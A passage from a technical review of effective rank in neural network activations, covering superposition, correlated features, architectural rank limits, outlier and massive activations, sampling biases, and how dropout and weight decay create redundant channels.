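Suppose we remove the 990 sparse features and fill their 90 dimensions with Gaussian noise that has a variance of 0.011 in every direction. The covariance matrix is exactly the same as before, so the effective rank is still 58, the entropy formula applied to variances still gives 16.5, and the participation ratio is still 12. The new layer has ten features and some noise. (In a finite sample the two spectra would differ slightly through sampling error.)

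The layers differ only in their higher moments, which are averages of third and higher powers of the activations. Kurtosis, for example, is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for any normal distribution and larger for values that are usually near the mean but occasionally very far from it. If the sparse features all overlap equally, kurtosis is about 12 along any one feature's direction and averages about 6 along a random direction in the same 90 dimensions. In the noise layer, it is 3 along every direction in those dimensions.

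These fourth moments also help determine whether superposition is worthwhile. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022) with independent features of equal variance. When the features' kurtosis is above 3, the best solution can give a feature of medium importance a fraction of a dimension, shared with other features. When the kurtosis is below 3, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. A feature active on one input in a thousand has a kurtosis of about 1,000. In this model, the benefit of sharing dimensions therefore depends on kurtosis, which has no effect on the spectrum.

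Gaussian noise can exactly reproduce the spectrum of any layer's activations, so it is useful as an experimental control.

### Correlated features

Correlation between features can lower effective rank even without superposition. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The eigenvalues of C are 1.9, for the direction in which the features rise together, and 0.1, for the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The effective rank is 1.6, whereas it would be 2 if the features were uncorrelated.

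When there are fewer dimensions than features, correlation also affects how training arranges the feature directions. Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied this in small autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then rebuild it. Correlated features usually ended up at right angles to each other when there was room. With less room, they ended up side by side, so that interference between them was positive. With too little room even for that, the network merged two features a and b by storing only their first principal component, (a + b)/√2, and lost the difference between them.

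One of their experiments had three pairs of features and two hidden dimensions. The two features in a pair were always active on the same inputs, but with independent sizes. When the features were active on less than about 5% of inputs, their six directions formed a hexagon, with each pair side by side. As the features became more frequent, the pairs merged one after another. All three had merged once the features were active on about 25% of inputs, and above about 50% the solution closely resembled principal component analysis (PCA).

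Elhage and colleagues took this as a hint that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies. Stronger correlation favours PCA, greater sparsity favours superposition, and features that are both sparse and correlated lead to a mixture of the two. In this experiment, the change came from sparsity, since the correlation within a pair falls as the features become more frequent, from 0.75 when they are very rare to 0.6 when they are active half the time.

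### When interference helps

Pairs are a very simple form of correlation. Prieto and colleagues instead took passages of 20 consecutive records (lines or paragraphs) from Wikipedia articles and recorded which of 10,000 common words each contained. Every word is a feature with a value of 0 or 1, so the complete list of features is known in advance. They trained autoencoders with a ReLU to compress the 10,000 values into a few hundred numbers and reconstruct the original values.

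In these networks, interference is sometimes useful. For example, suppose two features always have the same value f, and the network stores both along one axis, each with a weight of 1/√2. The activation is (f + f)/√2 = √2·f. Reading either feature with the same weight returns the correct value, f. Half of this value comes from the feature's own signal and half from interference by the other feature.

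Prieto and colleagues generalise this to a linear autoencoder, which has no ReLU. The best linear autoencoder with m dimensions projects the features onto their top m principal directions. If the features vary in at most m directions, the reconstruction is exact. The interference on feature i from correlated features then equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, which is exactly the part of fᵢ missing from the feature's own signal.

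Real text varies in more directions than that, but a modest number of them explains much of its variance. A network can then use correlated words to help reconstruct the input and a ReLU with a negative bias to suppress the remaining false positives.

A small width and weight decay both favour the PCA solution. A narrow layer can't keep many features apart. Weight decay is a training penalty on the sum of squared weights, which is only m in the PCA solution. If the network instead relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, each feature direction needs a length of about 1, so the sum is about d. For 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the sum is 200 in the PCA solution and about 10,000 if the network relies on the ReLU and represents every word.

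Their experiments fit this account. In a synthetic test with 12 features whose correlations follow a cycle, like the months of the year, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, which was also the PCA solution. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and the ReLU filtered the interference. With twelve, every feature had its own direction. On the Wikipedia data, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

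The clearest evidence that interference helps comes from words connected with the Beatles. When "Beatles" was the only active word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. In real passages, the R² for "Beatles" and for the band members' surnames was above 0.5. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the test passages that contained it.

Superposition is linear when a linear decoder can recover the features, as in the PCA solution. There, the frame operator WWᵀ is the identity matrix, so all its eigenvalues are equal. But the eigenvalues of C are the m largest eigenvalues of Σ_f, so the spectrum of the activations matches the leading part of the spectrum of the data.

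How far this lowers effective rank depends on how quickly the data's eigenvalues fall. In a layer with 100 dimensions, if the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k, the effective rank is about 84 and the participation ratio about 16. If it is proportional to 1/k², they are about 40 and 2.5.

### Superposition or ordinary compression?

Whether the PCA solution counts as superposition depends partly on the definition. Prieto and colleagues write that PCA "can be viewed as a form of superposition", and it can meet both conditions of their definition, because the feature directions overlap and, if the correlations are strong enough, a decoder recovers the individual features. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, for example, the twelve months formed a circle, each at its own position, and a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98.

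That score alone doesn't show that interference contributed anything. Twelve nearly perpendicular directions fit easily into 1,000 dimensions, and the definition counts even a tiny overlap. The Beatles comparison is stronger evidence because it measures reconstruction with and without interference.

Elhage and colleagues introduced superposition as "compression beyond what a linear model would do". PCA is what a linear model does, so by this description it is ordinary compression. Their more formal criterion counts any linear representation in which WᵀW has no inverse, which includes PCA whenever there are more features than dimensions. But the criterion also includes a layer that drops some of its features, so it is too broad to settle whether PCA is superposition.

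A more substantial argument is that linear superposition of more features than dimensions is possible only when the features themselves vary in few directions, to within a tolerance ε. If every feature is rescaled to a variance of 1 and a linear decoder recovers all d features from m dimensions with an R² of at least 1 − ε, then the top m principal components of the features must explain at least a fraction 1 − ε of their total variance. A sceptic can reasonably say that such a layer stores m quantities, and that the d features are different combinations of them.

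In one of the networks with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found 522 words in linear superposition and 4,073 in non-linear superposition, using an R² threshold of 0.5. The 522 words alone don't show that the layer holds more features than dimensions. Adding the other 4,073 gives 5.7 features per dimension, but that count depends on non-linear decoding. The threshold is also lenient, since it accepts a word when the decoder explains only half of its variance.

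At 200 dimensions, where clustering was strongest, the network reconstructed many words only partially. Even words with an R² below 0.3 formed meaningful clusters. Such words fail the recoverability condition at any strict tolerance, and "lossy compression" is the better description.

Mistaking linear structure for superposition can lead to wrong conclusions, as in a dispute that Shi and colleagues review. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. The network had a lower error than one that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, so they concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the target also contained a linear mixture of the inputs, introduced by the network's design. The advantage disappeared when they removed this mixture. They plot single runs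 and do not fully explain the mechanism.

A few directions can also represent many things when the inputs are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to state the relative position of pairs of US cities, such as Seattle being north-west of Denver. They used 1,000 cities and gave no city pair special weight, so the cities were uncorrelated. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities from their embeddings with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell only from 98% to 93% when they kept the directions that carry the coordinates and replaced the rest, more than 90% of the dimensions, with their averages. Latitude and longitude are only two features, and they don't need to overlap, but someone who counted each city as a feature would find 1,000 features in a small subspace and might infer heavy superposition.

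Measuring the correlations between features is more useful for interpreting effective rank than deciding whether to call their arrangement superposition. If the features vary in few directions, that alone can account for a low effective rank, but if they are uncorrelated and have similar variance, a low effective rank needs another explanation.

### What individual features add to the spectrum

The spectral theory of Ivanov and colleagues connects the eigenvalues of WWᵀ to individual features. A feature's spectral measure is the fraction of its squared length that lies in each eigenspace, the set of directions that share one eigenvalue. The feature's capacity is its squared length divided by the average of the eigenvalues, each weighted by the fraction in its eigenspace.

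For example, "rock" lies entirely in the plane with eigenvalue 1.5, so its capacity is 1/1.5 = 2/3. "Heads" lies entirely on the axis with eigenvalue 2, so its capacity is 1/2. The three eigenvalues alone don't determine which feature has which capacity. Ivanov and colleagues point out that two models can have similar overall spectra while their features are distributed very differently across the eigenspaces.

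The theory also explains why the packed and half-silent layers in the previous section have identical spectra. For a tight frame of unit directions, the eigenvalue of WWᵀ is the number of features per dimension, but the eigenvalue of C is that number multiplied by the variance of each feature.

The directions with the largest eigenvalues in WWᵀ can even have the smallest in C. In the 100-channel example, the ten dense directions have eigenvalue 1 in both WWᵀ and C, while the other ninety have eigenvalue 11 in WWᵀ and 0.011 in C. The most crowded directions therefore have the least variance. The participation ratio is about 92 for WWᵀ and 12 for the activations, so a flat spectrum in the weights doesn't guarantee a flat one in the activations.

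The theory has so far been tested mainly in toy models. Ivanov and colleagues checked only in these models that the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, and they haven't directly measured whether features in larger networks lie in single eigenspaces. The feature directions in their toy models are the columns of a weight matrix, but in a trained language model we would first have to estimate them, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, and the resulting eigenvalues would depend on the size of its dictionary.

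## Can the architecture or the measurement alone make effective rank low?

Some layers can't reach a high effective rank because of their shape, and a poor measurement can give a low value for a layer that uses all its directions. Both are worth ruling out before considering superposition, redundancy or unused capacity.

### Layers that cannot reach full rank

A linear map can't increase rank. If a layer multiplies 64 numbers by a weight matrix to produce 256, its outputs vary in at most 64 directions, because every output is a combination of the same 64 inputs. A 1×1 convolution from 64 to 256 channels does this at each position in an image, so before the activation function, the rank ratio of its output is at most 64/256, or 0.25, however many features the input represents. A 3×3 convolution with the same numbers of channels doesn't have this limit, because each output combines 9 × 64 =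 576 numbers.

In the 1×1 case, at least 192 of the 256 channels are linear combinations of the other 64. They are redundant by definition, but the redundancy comes from the layer's shape, so training can't change it. Comparing the effective rank of such a layer with 64 is more informative than comparing it with 256. An effective rank of 60 gives a rank ratio of only 0.23, even though it is 94% of the maximum.

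A nonlinearity can raise the effective rank of the activations above the ceiling. Suppose two channels carry x and −x, where x follows a standard normal distribution. Their effective rank is 1. After a ReLU, they carry max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), which are no longer proportional to each other, and their effective rank is 1.94. The ReLU adds no information, since both channels are still functions of x.

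Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have similar ceilings. Their MLP blocks process each token (a word or part of a word) separately and begin by expanding its activation vector with a linear "up-projection". *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) lists the widths of 13 models. These widths cap the up-projection's rank ratio at values from 0.17 in Gemma 3 1B, which expands 1,152 channels to 6,912, to 0.38 in Llama 3.2 3B. The block then multiplies the up-projection by a nonlinear gate, and the product's rank ratio can exceed this cap.

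Attention heads, which move information between tokens, have a tighter limit. In the standard design that Wang and colleagues describe, a layer with d channels and H heads gives each head d/H dimensions. With 4,096 channels and 32 heads, the output of one head has a rank of at most 128 and a rank ratio of at most 0.03, whatever the head attends to. The limits of all the heads add up to d, so this argument gives no ceiling for the attention layer as a whole. (Measured values for whole attention layers come in a later section.)

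These ceilings apply to the output of a single operation. When a network adds that output to an earlier activation, as in the residual stream, the sum can have a rank as high as the two ranks added together.

### Does rank fall with depth?

*Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) shows that a network's rank can stay the same or fall with depth, but can't rise. The paper defines the rank up to a given layer as the highest rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of that layer's activations with respect to the input. By the chain rule, this Jacobian is the product of the individual layers' Jacobians, and a product of matrices never has a higher rank than any of its factors.

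Feng and colleagues found falling rank in ResNets, MLP-Mixers and vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Full Jacobians required too much computation, so they used derivatives with respect to a 16×16 patch of the image and counted singular values above a threshold. They also counted the principal directions of the final features needed to keep 95% of the classification accuracy. ResNet-50 needed 131 of 2,048, and the small vision transformer ViT-T needed 109 of 192.

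Depth can lower effective rank even without training. Feng and colleagues prove that if the layers' Jacobians are independent Gaussian matrices, every other singular value of their product shrinks exponentially with depth relative to the largest. For a network 1,000 units wide, their formula implies that the ratio of the 500th singular value to the largest falls by about 29% per layer, to less than a ten-millionth after 50 layers. If the layers are linear and the inputs vary equally in all directions, these singular values are proportional to the standard deviations of the activations along their principal directions, so effective rank collapses as well.

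But the theorem doesn't imply that effective rank falls with depth in ordinary networks. Jacobian rank counts the directions in which the activations can move when the input changes slightly. A curved surface can have few such directions at every point and still extend in many directions overall. In the ReLU example above, the Jacobian has rank 1 before and after the ReLU, but the effective rank rises from 1 to 1.94.

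Later measurements also show effective rank rising and falling with depth. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports that in Evo, a model of DNA sequences, effective rank peaks at layers 9 and 10 and drops at layer 11, where a few extremely large activation values appear.

### Outlier channels

Suppose a layer has 100 channels that vary independently. In 99 of them the standard deviation is 1, and in the last it is 100. The standard deviations add up to 199, and the effective rank is

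$$\exp\Big(\ln 199-\tfrac{100}{199}\ln 100\Big)\approx 20.$$

The participation ratio is only 1.02, because the outlier channel has 10,000 times the variance of any other. Without that channel, both measures equal 99.

Channels with unusual scales are common in the residual streams of transformers. Caples and Neuhaus note in a LessWrong post that mathematical accounts of the architecture predict channels of about the same scale, but that in practice the scales vary widely. After ruling out several alternatives, researchers at Anthropic suspected that the cause was Adam, a widely used optimiser that normalises its updates separately for each channel.

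Dividing each channel by its standard deviation removes the problem in this example and gives an effective rank of 100. But a channel with almost no variance that carries only noise then counts as much as any other, and the result changes if we rotate the activations, whereas ordinary effective rank doesn't. A simpler check is to compute effective rank with and without the few largest channels.

### Massive activations

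An outlier can also come from a single token. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a handful of coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. These values are concentrated at one token position and are largely the same for every input. Sun and colleagues (2024), whose work is reviewed in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), reported that there are usually fewer than ten such coordinates.

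A single token can make effective rank low even when the other tokens' activations spread evenly over all directions. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and a layer has 100 channels. The activation vectors of 999 tokens have length 1 and spread evenly over all 100 directions, but the first token's vector has length 1,000. The effective rank is then about 5 and the participation ratio about 1.002. Centring barely changes this, because subtracting the mean over T tokens removes only about 1/T (here 0.1%) of the first token's contribution to the sum of squares.

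*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for uncentred activations. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value is at least M, so one direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. If the first of 1,000 tokens has a vector 100 times as long as each of the others, this lower bound is about 91%.

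They tested the explanation in Llama 3 8B by deleting the MLP output that creates the massive activation. The entropy of the squared singular values, which normally falls to 0.02 in the middle layers, then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5. The paper labels these values both as bits and as normalised entropy, so they are more useful for comparison than for counting directions. In the intact models, entropy recovers in the last layers, mainly because the vectors of the other tokens grow until the first token's vector no longer dominates.

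Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the low entropy as compression of information in the middle layers. They also found that linear probes for classification tasks worked best in those layers, and suggest that compression helps. But the low entropy comes almost entirely from the first token of each text. It would barely change whether the other tokens varied in many directions or few. To find out whether those tokens are compressed, we would have to measure the entropy again without the first token.

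It is also unclear how much the dominant direction contributes to later computation. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) finds that massive activations lie in directions that the attention and MLP blocks largely ignore when they read from the residual stream. Yet earlier work cited in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) found that the model collapses when even the largest few are set to zero. These findings could both be true because transformers rescale each activation vector by its size, so a huge coordinate can affect the result even if the next weight matrix ignores its direction. Excluding massive activations from a measurement of effective rank is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't show that the model can do without them.

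Training choices affect whether these outliers appear. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes how Park and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers by replacing the Adam optimiser. Two models could therefore represent similar features but have very different effective ranks because they were trained with different optimisers.

### Too few inputs

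After centring, n activation vectors have a rank of at most n − 1. With 500 inputs and 4,096 channels, the rank ratio can't exceed about 0.12. Measured effective rank is still biased downward when there are more inputs than channels, because in any finite sample some directions vary more than others by chance, which makes the spectrum look less even than it is.

The table shows approximate values for a layer whose 1,000 channels are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The correct value of both measures is 1,000.

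| Independent inputs | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 805 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 987 | 909 |

For a layer like this with D channels, the participation ratio measured from n samples is about nD/(n + D), which is half the correct value when n = D. Chun and colleagues show that the participation ratio is highly biased in small samples and that all existing measures of this kind depend on sample size. They propose a corrected estimator and report that its value stays the same as the sample grows, including on activations from a large language model.

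Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting 10 million vectors for layers with a few thousand channels. They repeated one measurement on five separate samples of this size and got a mean effective rank of 2,523.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4.

Averaging over small batches doesn't remove the bias, because the effective rank of each batch still can't exceed its number of tokens. Szatkowski and colleagues computed effective rank batch by batch and divided the average by the layer's width. They found lower values in larger models, which they interpreted as greater redundancy. Their description of the calculation doesn't give the number of tokens per batch. With 1,000 tokens, for example, the ratio inside the MLP block couldn't exceed 0.14 for Gemma 3 1B or 0.05 for Gemma 3 27B, because the larger model is wider. Some of the decline could come from this limit.

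### Narrow data

A large sample can still cover only part of what a layer represents. If every input is a photograph of a dog, features that distinguish cars from ships add no variance.

Wang and colleagues measured an effective rank of 2,000 on computer code and 3,140 on a broad Chinese corpus in the same layer of Qwen3-8B, a language model with 4,096 channels in its residual stream. These are rank ratios of 0.49 and 0.77. The effective rank of the MLP block's outputs barely differed, at 3,495 and 3,558, so one factor can't correct for the effect of the data across the whole model.

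A low effective rank measured on narrow data is accurate for that data. But it isn't a property of the layer, so we can't conclude from it, for instance, that half of the layer's directions are unused.

### Activations without centring

A mean that isn't subtracted can dominate the spectrum, much as an outlier channel does. Suppose 100 channels vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and each has a mean of 10. The mean vector has length 10 × √100 = 100, so the uncentred matrix has one singular value about 100 times as large as each of the other 99. The effective rank is again about 20 and the participation ratio is about 1.02. Centring raises both to 100.

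Leaving out centring usually lowers the effective rank, especially in layers with a ReLU, where channels are never negative and any active channel therefore has a positive mean. It can also raise the effective rank slightly. For example, if the activations vary along a single line that doesn't pass through the origin, the centred matrix has rank 1 and the uncentred one has rank 2.

### Spatial positions counted as separate samples

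A convolutional layer produces one activation vector for each position in an image. With a 56×56 grid, 100 images give 313,600 vectors, far more than the layer's 256 channels. These vectors aren't independent, because neighbouring positions see overlapping patches of the image, and even distant ones may share its lighting, texture and subject. If all positions in an image had the same vector, there would be only 100 distinct vectors, and the rank ratio couldn't exceed 99/256, or 0.39.

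A less extreme case shows how quickly the sample shrinks. Suppose the 256 channels are independent and have equal variance, but any two positions in the same image have a correlation of 0.5 in each channel. For m positions per image with correlation ρ, the number of independent vectors that would give the participation ratio the same bias is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho^2}.$$

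Here n is 313,600 and m is 3,136, so the effective sample is about 400 vectors. The participation ratio is about 156 instead of 256. Real correlations vary with distance, so this formula is only a rough guide.

Sampling more images solves the problem, but sampling more positions from the same images helps much less. Taking one random position from each of many images avoids correlations within images. Averaging each channel over all positions also gives one vector per image, but it removes the variation within images, so it measures only variation between images.

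Text has the same problem. Wang and colleagues note that activations from different positions in a document are often highly correlated, and they shuffle activations before training sparse autoencoders. Shuffling makes each training batch more varied, but it doesn't change the covariance matrix of a fixed sample, which doesn't depend on row order.

### What to report with an effective rank

Two effective ranks are comparable only if these details match or the reader can allow for the differences:

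- The formula, and whether it uses singular values or variances.
- The exact place in the network, including whether the activations come before or after the nonlinearity and the residual addition.
- The number of channels and any lower ceiling that the architecture sets.
- The dataset, the number of activation vectors, and the number of separate images or documents they came from.
- How the researcher chose positions or tokens, and whether the first token and other special tokens were among them.
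- Whether the calculation used all the vectors together or averaged over batches.
- Any centring or rescaling, and the set of vectors that supplied the means and standard deviations.
- The rule for excluding outliers, with the value before and after exclusion. Wang and colleagues, for example, left out vectors whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean.
- The value from a sample half the size. If it is clearly lower, the full sample is probably too small as well.

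Repeating the measurement on an untrained copy of the network also shows how low the effective rank was before training.

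## When are redundant channels the cause?

Redundancy lowers effective rank because a copy of a signal adds no new direction. If 500 channels carry ten signals, with 50 copies of each, the activations vary in only ten directions. Researchers can test for this redundancy in two ways. They should be able to predict any channel's value from the other channels, and the network should tolerate losing some copies of a signal but not all of them. If the channels are unused, the network can lose all of them without performing worse.

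### Why copies can be useful

Suppose two channels carry the same signal x, which has a variance of 1, and each adds its own independent noise with a variance of ¼. The noise in their average has a variance of

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}{2}\right)=\frac{\tfrac14+\tfrac14}{4}=\frac18,$$

which is half the noise of a single channel. A linear readout explains 80% of the variance of x from one channel and 89% from both. Losing one copy therefore costs nine percentage points, while losing both costs everything.

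Averaging k copies of a channel reduces the noise variance to 1/k of its original value, so the second copy helps far more than the fiftieth. This requires the noise to be independent across copies. Averaging does not remove noise that arises in an earlier layer and reaches every copy equally.

Noisy copies can keep effective rank high, so a layer can be far more redundant than its effective rank suggests. In the layer with ten signals on 500 channels, suppose each signal has a standard deviation of 1 and each channel adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise makes up only 1% of the variance, but it adds 490 directions and raises the effective rank to about 97. The participation ratio is only 10.2.

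### How training produces copies

Dropout, a common training method, sets a random subset of a layer's channels to zero at every step. The network loses a signal carried by a single channel whenever dropout zeroes that channel, so it benefits from spreading the signal over several.

Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, show why dropout favors redundant channels in a network with squared-error loss and dropout on its last hidden layer. On average, dropout adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the channels' squared contributions to the output. Splitting a contribution y equally between two channels halves this penalty, because 2(y/2)² = y²/2.

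The same penalty makes channels alike. Suppose two channels together must produce a target value on each training input. Many splits fit the data equally well, but the sum of squares is smallest when the channels contribute identically, each supplying half of the target on every input. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (2018) gives a related result for linear networks with one hidden layer, where dropout tends to equalise the lengths of the hidden units' weight vectors. Equal lengths don't by themselves make the units copies, since the vectors can still point in different directions.

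In one of Zhang and Xu's experiments, networks with 1,000 hidden units learned to fit a simple curve. The units' input weights stayed close to their random starting values without dropout, but gathered on a few orientations with it. Dropout also reduced the number of distinct input-weight directions in a ResNet-18 that Zhang and Xu trained on CIFAR-10 images. They counted weight vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.95 as having the same direction. When they trained without dropout on batches of only two examples, which also makes training noisy, the weights didn't gather noticeably.

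Initial weights can also produce duplicate units. Two units that start with identical incoming and outgoing weights compute the same value and receive the same gradient, so ordinary training without dropout never separates them. Random initialisation prevents exact matches, but units can still become redundant, depending on how the initial weights are drawn. Zhang and Xu contrast a "linear regime", where weights stay near their starting values, with a "condensed regime", where active units gather on a few orientations even without dropout.

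Correlated inputs make channels redundant even when their weights are not similar. If two neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.95 and two channels each read a different one, either channel explains about 90% of the other's variance. The channels' weight vectors are perpendicular, and their activations differ on images where the two pixels differ. This redundancy comes partly from the data, so a broader dataset might remove it.

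Width and weight decay can together have a similar effect to dropout. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* reports that they can produce clones, which are groups of neurons that can each replace the full last hidden layer. In a network with 512 neurons in that layer, about 100 chosen at random were enough to classify nearly all the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, without retraining. For CIFAR-100, about 200 of 1,024 were enough. Beyond those sizes, the gap between the test error and its limit shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons, just as the error of an average shrinks with the number of independent measurements.

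Clones did not form without weight decay. One possible reason is that averaging also keeps the readout weights small. If a readout combines k noisy copies with weights that add up to 1, the noise in the result is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay penalises that same sum, which is smallest when every copy has weight 1/k.

Width alone did not produce clones either. In a ResNet-50 with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer, four times the standard number, a random half of the neurons could not reconstruct the rest on ImageNet. This network still misclassified about 8% of its training images, and clones appeared only in networks that fit their training data perfectly.

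### Inferring redundancy from the eigenvalues

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat a layer's activations as a code, like one for sending messages over a noisy line. An efficient code uses every available pattern, while a redundant code leaves many unused so that the receiver can repair errors. They therefore infer redundancy from how fast the covariance eigenvalues fall. They fit a power law,

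$$\lambda_k\propto k^{\alpha},$$

to the 10th through 50th eigenvalues and interpret a more negative α as more redundancy.

Marshall and Kirchner applied this analysis to the language model GPT-2 XL and to an image autoencoder built on ResNet-18. In the autoencoder, α was just below −1 in the early layers, rose above −1 in the middle and fell to −1 or below at the end. They concluded that the code is more redundant in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. They note that the spectrum of natural images falls with an exponent of about −1, so the redundancy in the early layers may come from the input. In GPT-2 XL, α stayed above −1 throughout, which they interpret as a less redundant code.

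The training details of the autoencoder are unclear. Marshall and Kirchner's main text describes training on ImageNet without dropout, but their methods section describes an encoder pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% dropout.

Their second test measures how smoothly the activations change. They showed the autoencoder a dot moving in a circle, recorded a layer's activations for each frame and projected them onto three random directions, which traces a curve over time. The "action" of this curve is half its squared speed, added up over time, so a jagged curve has a higher action than a smooth one. They averaged the action over 1,000 random projections. The curves were jagged in early layers and smoother in later ones, and the action was generally lower where the eigenvalues fell faster.

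Marshall and Kirchner explain the link between smoothness and eigenvalue decay with a formula in which the average action is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues. If the largest eigenvalue is 1 and α is −2, this sum stays below 1.65 however wide the layer is. If α is −0.7, the sum keeps growing with width, from about 24 for 1,000 directions to 50 for 10,000. But their derivation uses the curve's distance from its mean in place of its speed. The observed association may be real, but the eigenvalues alone can't determine the action, because playing the same frames in random order would make the curve far more jagged without changing any eigenvalue.

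### Rare features can produce the same decay

Steep eigenvalue decay doesn't require redundancy. Suppose each channel carries one feature of size 1, the features are independent, and the k-th is active with probability 0.1/k. The k-th variance is then nearly proportional to 1/k, so α is about −1. The channels are independent, and removing any of them loses a feature. Correlated features can produce the same decay, even if each has its own channel. The channels can then be partly predicted from one another, but this overlap comes from the data.

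Rescaling every channel to a variance of 1 distinguishes independent features from redundant channels. The spectrum becomes flat if the features are independent but stays steep if the layer is full of copies. This check fails if the features don't line up with the channels.

For example, a layer with 1,024 channels could have 1,024 uncorrelated features with perpendicular directions, each spread evenly over all the channels, where the k-th feature has a variance of 1/k². All the channels have the same variance, so rescaling changes nothing. A linear fit on the other 1,023 channels predicts any one channel with an R² of 0.998, although the layer has as many features as channels and no unused dimensions.

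Removing one channel from this layer looks harmless because the R² of the best linear decoder, summed over all features, falls only from 1,024 to 1,023, and the loss is spread thinly across the features. Removing half the channels lowers the total to 512, and the features with the least variance lose the most. Predictability between channels is therefore good evidence that the remaining channels carry most of the variance, but weaker evidence that they carry every feature. The loss can also fail to show up in average accuracy if the missing features matter only on rare inputs.

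### Channel overlap in convolutional networks

Another way to look for redundancy is to check whether images that are similar in one channel's activations are also similar in another's. Bonet, Ortega and colleagues (2021) did this in *Channel redundancy and overlap in convolutional neural networks with channel-wise NNK graphs* for a small CIFAR-10 classifier with six convolutional layers of 16 channels each. They chose each image's neighbours using non-negative kernel (NNK) regression.

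For each channel, they compared the feature maps of 1,000 training images to find each image's nearest neighbours. They then discarded any neighbour that lay in much the same direction as a closer one, leaving a small set that surrounds the image. Their overlap score is the number of neighbours that two channels share, divided by the average number of neighbours per channel.

The overlap between channels' neighbours was substantial in the shallow layers and lowest in the last convolutional layer. Even there, a few channels shared many neighbours, while others were nearly independent. In one example, two channels grouped an image with vehicles and with light or blue backgrounds, while a third grouped it with images from other classes.

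The score measures similarity rather than copying. Two channels that respond to different aspects of vehicles could have the same neighbours, even if neither channel's exact values could be predicted from the other's. The score also doesn't measure waste. Across networks with different dropout rates, Bonet and colleagues found that more overlap in the last convolutional layer went with lower test error.

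### Does dropout increase redundancy or reduce features?

Marshall and Kirchner argue that dropout favours redundant codes. If each layer drops a fraction D of its channels, a code without redundancy loses that fraction of its information at every layer and keeps (1 − D)ᴺ after N layers. A code that can repair the damage keeps 1 − D. With 20% dropout and ten layers, the first keeps 11% and the second keeps 80%. In their experiments, stronger dropout generally made the eigenvalues fall faster. In the middle and late layers, it also made the spectrum more like a step, with some large eigenvalues and then a sharp drop, as they would expect from an error-correcting code.

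Bereska and colleagues trained small networks with 16 to 128 hidden units on three tasks at once. Each task was to determine whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. They measured superposition by counting effective features from the entries of a sparse autoencoder. Dropout lowered this count by up to 50%, although they had expected that such redundancy might raise it.

These results measure different things and can easily both be true. Suppose a layer has four channels and two independent features with equal variance, and the channels carry

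$$f_1,\quad f_2,\quad f_1+f_2,\quad f_1-f_2.$$

The network can lose any two of these channels and still recover both features from the other two. The last two channels are polysemantic, but the feature directions are perpendicular, so there is no superposition and the effective rank is exactly 2. The redundancy protects against dropout, but it also lowers the effective rank and makes the channels more polysemantic. Without it, the same four channels could have held four features.

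Bereska and colleagues similarly propose that redundant encoding takes up room, so the network drops its less essential features. Narrow networks lost more features than wide ones, as this explanation predicts. But accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so some features may have disappeared because the network never learned the tasks well, rather than because copies displaced them.

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) provide more direct support in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*. They measured both effects in the same kind of network, with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Some networks learned to copy the first of two inputs and ignore the second, while others learned XOR, which outputs whether the two inputs differ. For pairs of neurons, they measured redundancy, the information about the next layer that each neuron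 provides separately, and synergy, the information available only from both together.

Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers on both the copying and XOR tasks. In the copying networks, it also removed information about the irrelevant second input. After training with dropout, these networks kept working until more than half of their neurons were removed. The XOR networks still failed quickly when they lost the neurons with the most synergy, because XOR depends on combining both inputs.

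| Work | Network | Quantity measured | Effect of more dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall and Kirchner | ResNet-18 autoencoder | Decay of covariance eigenvalues | Generally faster |
| Zhang and Xu | ResNet-18 classifier | Distinct directions of input weights | Fewer |
| Proca and colleagues | Two hidden layers of ten neurons | Redundant information between neurons | More |
| Bereska and colleagues | Small networks with 16 to 128 hidden units | Effective features | Up to 50% fewer |
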